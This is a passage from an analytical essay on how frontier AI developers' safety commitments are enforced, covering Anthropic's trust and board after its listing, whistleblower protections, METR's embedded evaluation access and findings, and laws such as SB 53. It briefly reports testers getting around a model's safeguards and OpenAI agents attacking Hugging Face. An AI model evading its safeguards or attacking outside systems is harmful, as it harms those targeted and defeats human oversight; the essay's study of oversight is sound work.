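The trustees may also lack a reliable majority on the board. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an edited version of a CTV News story, the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. If this is right, trustees who wanted to overrule Amodei could count on only three of seven votes. If the seventh director sided with him, they would lose, and the committee could block a replacement. Even a board that agreed with the trustees might take weeks to act,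 which is longer than some developers spend testing a model.

Critics earlier worried that investors could abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch raised the possibility in 2024, and Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors had that power. In a forum post, loops found no such provision in the certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust's unpublished agreement. After the listing, the threat may come from inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. This arrangement protects the trust from a hostile investor, but much less from the people who run the company and have already weakened its policy once.

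### Anthropic's listing as a source of pressure

WPXI reports that shareholders bought $81bn of Anthropic's stock in its listing, the largest on record. They have little formal power over the company's releases. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that they have no voice in how the company is run and must trust the founders to do the right thing. This partly helps protect a safety commitment, because investors who want a model released sooner can't vote for that.

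Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also protects its directors. They may hold back a profitable model to serve the company's public purpose, while directors of an ordinary company might fear a lawsuit for doing so. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar point about Twitter, whose directors faced a duty to accept Elon Musk's high offer. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have been required to consider more than the price, Head Topics reports.

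But that status gives outsiders almost no way to enforce restraint. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the company's duties, though a person harmed by a release could bring other claims. Even when shareholders sue, courts defer to directors who were well informed and had no conflict of interest. The duty to balance therefore permits Anthropic to keep its safety commitments but does little to require it to.

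The prospectus may also help because in it Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or give up opportunities, and that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Anyone who bought shares after reading this will find it harder to claim that a delay surprised them. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the document plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, presumably to make the company look more like a normal investment.

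Most of the financial pressure on Anthropic comes from the payments it owes rather than from shareholder votes. According to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by Mowshowitz, the company has agreed to pay about $450bn for cloud computing over seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of these contracts. Spread evenly, the payments would be $45bn to $64bn a year, compared with revenue of $35bn in the 12 months to September 2026. Anthropic would owe about $5bn to $7bn every six weeks, whether or not it had a new model to sell. It would still earn money from its existing models, and it had about $131bn in cash and short-term investments in June. It could afford a pause of a few months much more easily than one that lasted until its safety researchers were satisfied.

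Google has more direct influence. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30bn of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A missed launch could therefore cost Anthropic capital as well as sales. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it may not mind much if Anthropic misses a target.

The share price also puts pressure on the leaders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public purpose. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's value fell from $2tn on its first day of trading to about $1.3tn by the end of November, during a wider fall in AI shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Amodei, including some options. These were worth roughly $26bn at the closing price on 30 November, so a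 10% fall would cost him about $2.6bn on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which makes their personal loss smaller, but a fall may matter more to employees who haven't made such a pledge.

Anthropic announced its hold on new releases 11 days after the listing, so its leaders could evidently still choose restraint. But they had decided on the training delay before the shares began trading and had warned investors about it. An unexpected safety problem just before a launch that investors were counting on would be a harder test of the new structure.

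Control of the company would change again if the founders left. While they remain, they vote their special share together. If a majority of them can't agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the public shareholders, according to Popular AI, which would give investors the influence that the share was meant to deny them. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that once most of the founders have left and the share has expired, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which make it slower for anyone to take over the board.

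The trust would then become the most powerful body in the company. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share ends up with someone who doesn't care about its mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But that purpose includes no rule about when to hold back a model.

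## What staff, outside evaluators and the law add

Trustees and directors can enforce a commitment only if they know the company is about to break it. OpenAI's independent directors learned that Microsoft had skipped the safety review in India because an employee happened to mention it. In the first illustration, a developer keeps its promise if the chance of detection, p, times the loss from a breach, C, exceeds its gain from the release. Staff and outside evaluators can raise p. The law can raise both p and C, although the fines in the American statutes are small.

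### Employees who speak up

Suppose 20 people at a developer know that a model failed a safety test. If each has a 4% chance of reporting it outside the company, and they decide independently, the chance p that at least one does is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. That is enough for the leader to keep its promise in the first illustration, where p has to exceed 0.5. If modest pressure from the company lowers each person's chance to 1%, p falls to about 18%, which removes most of the deterrent, and the leader releases the model.

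In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been requiring departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

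Within a week of the report, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's earned shares and released most former employees from the promise. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Publicity worked quickly because the practice was hard to defend and at least one person had been willing to give up money for the right to talk about it.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower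 law was not enough because it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

California has since met part of that request. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, and it may not cover a product engineer who happens to find a hidden test result.

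However, SB 53 helps that engineer indirectly. It requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so breaking one now violates state law. California's general whistleblower statute already protects any employee who reports such a violation to the authorities. So the letter's complaint about legal but dangerous conduct is weaker in California wherever a framework contains a clear rule.

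Legal protection can't remove every reason to stay quiet. An employee who owns shares in a developer loses money if her warning delays a launch. Colleagues may also disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so the person who reports it risks looking foolish as well as disloyal. Staff have much more power when they act together, as they showed at OpenAI in November 2023, but they used it to bring back the chief executive, not to enforce a safety rule.

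The best evidence of staff affecting a launch is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after its researchers raised concerns. That autumn, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), in the progressive news outlet Common Dreams, referred to more general warnings from industry employees who feared that their newest models were becoming too powerful to control. Such warnings may help persuade legislators, but a regulator can do little with them unless somebody identifies the model and the test it failed. The people closest to the problem also need to reach someone who can act, as at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

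### Testing before release

Outside evaluators can look for a danger without waiting for an employee to report it. METR began as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release in March 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR had no formal arrangements or access commitments with the companies for these early exercises. It also quotes ARC's view that reliably judging GPT-4's riskier abilities would require testing the final version. Tests of an early version can't show what later training has added.

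Government testing became better established in 2024, when the American and British institutes ran their first joint test. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 90% of non-expert cybersecurity tasks and 36% of apprentice-level ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Testers also got around its safeguards and obtained answers it should have refused to give. Anthropic knew more than the public did before the launch. The institutes published these results in November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, so outsiders could not use them to argue for a delay.

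The institutes also could not have stopped the launch, because they tested the model under a voluntary agreement. The weakness they found was common in other models at the time. A rule that blocked any model with imperfect safeguards would have blocked nearly all of them, so an evaluator with a veto would first need a standard for how much failure to accept.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists partnerships for its tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, up to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR was able to test several models from China's DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement because the developers let anyone download them. A developer that keeps its model private can avoid a thorough outside test before release by declining to take part.

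### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Testing a finished model reveals little about how the company trained it or about more powerful models that only employees use. Dario Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators partly to fill this gap. They would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). They would also report incidents and assess training methods as well as completed models.

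On 15 October 2026, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of employees. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

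| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| 3 | Like an employee's | Similar to level 2 | METR |

Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and that it can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on.

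METR's team still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. The exception for privileged information could matter in a dispute about a release, because if executives ask their lawyers whether a model meets the company's safety policy, METR may never see the most candid discussion of it. Anthropic has an ordinary reason for the exception, since sharing legal advice with outsiders can forfeit its protection in court. But evaluators could ask staff about the facts behind the advice. The day before the announcement, METR had called on developers to allow private interviews with employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

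The terms that Reuters reported give METR no power to block a release and don't specify who can end the arrangement. Anthropic invited METR in under a voluntary commitment, so it can presumably ask METR to leave, though it would then have to explain this to the public and, since November, to its shareholders too. METR can presumably leave as well. Its resignation could be an effective warning, much as an auditor's resignation worries investors, but METR could give that warning only once and would lose its access.

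Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for evaluations. It does accept free use of companies' models, which its staff use for research and engineering as well as testing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A harsh report could put both this free use and METR's access to the models at risk. CNA reports that experts are concerned that developers choose their own evaluators. A company can't easily get METR to change its conclusions, but it could choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

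### What METR found

METR's earlier reviews show that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and said that it is hard to get people to estimate the effects of using models accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

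METR published two further assessments on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work had begun well before the embedded team's arrangement and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessments are still the best available evidence of what deep access can reveal.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is the more important of the two for Anthropic's commitments. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had private evidence and publicly questioned a developer's judgement about a threshold, which outsiders very rarely do. However, its conclusion came just over 16 weeks after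 15 July, and Anthropic had released several models in the meantime.

The second assessment estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR's staff examined company data for about 11 weeks and held around 15 interviews. They found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the current acceleration to the company's use of AI in research.

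The data included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that people who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend. The data make internal use more visible to outsiders, who otherwise have almost no way to observe it.

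The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The project's terms allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information.

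McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. That reason is plausible, but it also serves Anthropic's interests. The narrower redaction rules for the embedded team should make it easier to tell how much the company needs to hide, if METR uses its right to dispute redactions.

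Any effect of METR's two assessments on releases is hard to see. Four days after them, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The launch didn't obviously contradict METR's findings, because the threshold in question concerned automated research, which depends more on how Anthropic uses a model internally than on whether customers can buy it. At the end of the month, Anthropic announced its hold on further releases and a delay to its next training run. The assessments can't have prompted the training delay, which already appeared in the prospectus of 26 October, though METR had by then spent weeks questioning staff about the subject. They could have influenced the hold on releases, but Amodei's essay gives broader reasons for it.

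#### Whether OpenAI has matched Anthropic

OpenAI, too, promised in September to admit evaluators, and the evidence suggests it has only partly kept this promise. In mid-October, Reuters described OpenAI and one other company as seeking control over publication. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits both companies with letting evaluators in, but not with giving them full access.

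Anthropic's arrangement is easier to assess because the company has published the number of evaluators, what they can't see and how disputes over redactions work. If OpenAI published an equally specific account, people could judge whether it had matched Anthropic. The original pledge was so loose that a company could claim to have kept it by giving evaluators anything from a few supervised visits to a permanent office.

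### Laws that make developers follow their own rules

California's SB 53 turns a safety framework from a voluntary document into a legal duty for large developers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500m. In outline, such a company must:

1. publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, tests for catastrophic risk and decides whether its safeguards are adequate;
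2. follow that framework;
3. publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and of any part outsiders played in them;
4. report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. It also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about such risks or about their compliance with their frameworks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation.

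A developer now breaks the law if it releases a model without a report or against a clear rule in its own framework. Google's three-week delay in publishing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would be much harder to defend under this law than it was in 2025. Reading a framework narrowly is also riskier, because a judge may eventually interpret the text. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was an early attempt to use the law in this way. A developer can still amend its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which is close to what the Seoul signatories had already promised voluntarily.

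New York's RAISE Act is similar in its final form. An earlier version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators dropped that ban in negotiations. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its code of practice explains how they can comply, which includes deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they proceed. Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused, but the act's duties still apply to companies that don't sign.

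| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Basic duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Much the same | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Power to stop a release | None in the act | None in the act | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

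The Midas Project argues that a $1m penalty does little to deter companies as valuable as these. Anthropic's revenue was $35bn in the 12 months to September 2026, or about $1m every 15 minutes. In the first illustration, where a release is worth $500m, the leader would make the same decision even if it were certain to pay 20 fines of $1m. A European fine of 3% of Anthropic's revenue would be just over $1bn, about the same as C in that illustration. The Commission's power to withdraw a model also creates some of what Shepsle called imperative credibility, but only in Europe and usually after the release.

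State AI laws may also prove temporary. The Midas Project reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress agreed, developers' frameworks could become voluntary again. Amodei wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules, and he opposes letting compliance with it protect companies from claims for harm.

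### Misleading customers and investors

Older laws can apply to a voluntary promise even if no AI statute mentions it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, including statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC has long used this ban against companies that break their own privacy promises. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled charges that it had misled users by telling them their messages would disappear, a promise no law had required it to make.

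A developer could face a similar claim if it told customers that it never released a model above a threshold without adequate safeguards, and then released one without them. The claim would be weaker if the company had promised only to take safety seriously, because that statement is hard to prove false. Deception law therefore gives lawyers a reason to make promises vaguer. It also doesn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model and describing the danger accurately, because it punishes companies for misleading people about their conduct, not for the conduct itself.

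Securities law works in much the same way for Anthropic now that it has public shareholders. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material false statement in the registration documents, usually without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The prospectus's statements about weighing public benefit against profit are much less useful to a plaintiff than its specific claims, because courts tend to dismiss cases based on general aspirations. The prospectus's warnings about delay would help Anthropic defend a decision to hold back a model.

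Investors sue to recover their own losses, so their lawsuits are a poor way to protect everyone else's safety. A shareholder may have no complaint about a reckless launch until it lowers the share price. But the listing gives Anthropic's employees another legal protection, because federal law prohibits a listed company from punishing staff who report that it has deceived shareholders. This might protect an employee who reported that the company had described a failed test as a success.

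An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, seeking an injunction and civil penalties. An injunction could matter more than the penalties because it could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The case may also show whether judges will examine a developer's safety decisions closely or defer to its technical staff.

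### Whether enforcement makes promises thinner

If breaking a promise can lead to a fine, a company has a reason to promise less. Anthropic's response to SB 53 is the strongest evidence for this. It had endorsed the bill and could have submitted its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead. The Midas Project describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic had shown it would write "one submission for the law and a different submission 'for real'".

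The Midas Project points out that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the thinner document would probably find that the company complied. The certifiers of Responsible Care had the same problem. OpenAI also wrote a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, though that one at least includes an instruction not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

Anthropic's choice also suggests that the law has some force, because companies don't usually draft around a rule they expect to ignore. A fine of $1m means almost nothing to Anthropic, so its lawyers must have been worried about something else, such as a public finding that the company had broken the law, or private lawsuits that relied on that finding.

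Anthropic removed the promise to pause from the stronger document in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and nobody could stop it. This supports the case for a thin binding rule. A sixth illustration, with invented figures, shows when a thin rule does better. Suppose a strong voluntary policy would prevent 80% of the harm from dangerous releases, but leaders keep to it only 40% of the time when it is expensive. On average it prevents 32% of the harm. A thin legal rule would prevent only 20%, but leaders obey it 90% of the time, so it prevents 18% on average. The strong policy is still better with these figures, but it would be worse if leaders kept to it less than 22.5% of the time.

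If a company has both a voluntary policy and a legal duty, the law still protects people when leaders abandon the policy. Together they prevent about 43% of the harm in this example. But the company might treat legal compliance as sufficient and take its voluntary policy less seriously. If the chance that leaders keep to the strong policy fell from 40% to below about 23%, people would be worse off than without the law. There is little evidence of such a large effect at Anthropic. The company said it dropped the pause because of competition, and later that year it delayed models and training without being legally required to.

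However, the reply works only if the thin rule requires something. Even perfect compliance with the Frontier Compliance Framework apparently wouldn't have made Anthropic pause. SB 53's fixed duties are more useful here, because a company must report incidents, publish an assessment with a new model and not retaliate against whistleblowers, whatever its own framework says. Those duties mostly make outsiders more likely to learn about a danger, and do much less to make a developer hold back a model after disclosing one.

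Legislators could close this gap by setting minimum standards for what a framework must contain. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for officials to write good technical rules. The Midas Project partly agrees, but notes that companies don't write the accounting rules used to audit them. In the United States, an expert nonprofit writes those rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the required outcomes and license private bodies to work out the tests. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so at least one person at a leading developer has argued that developers shouldn't write the technical rules themselves.
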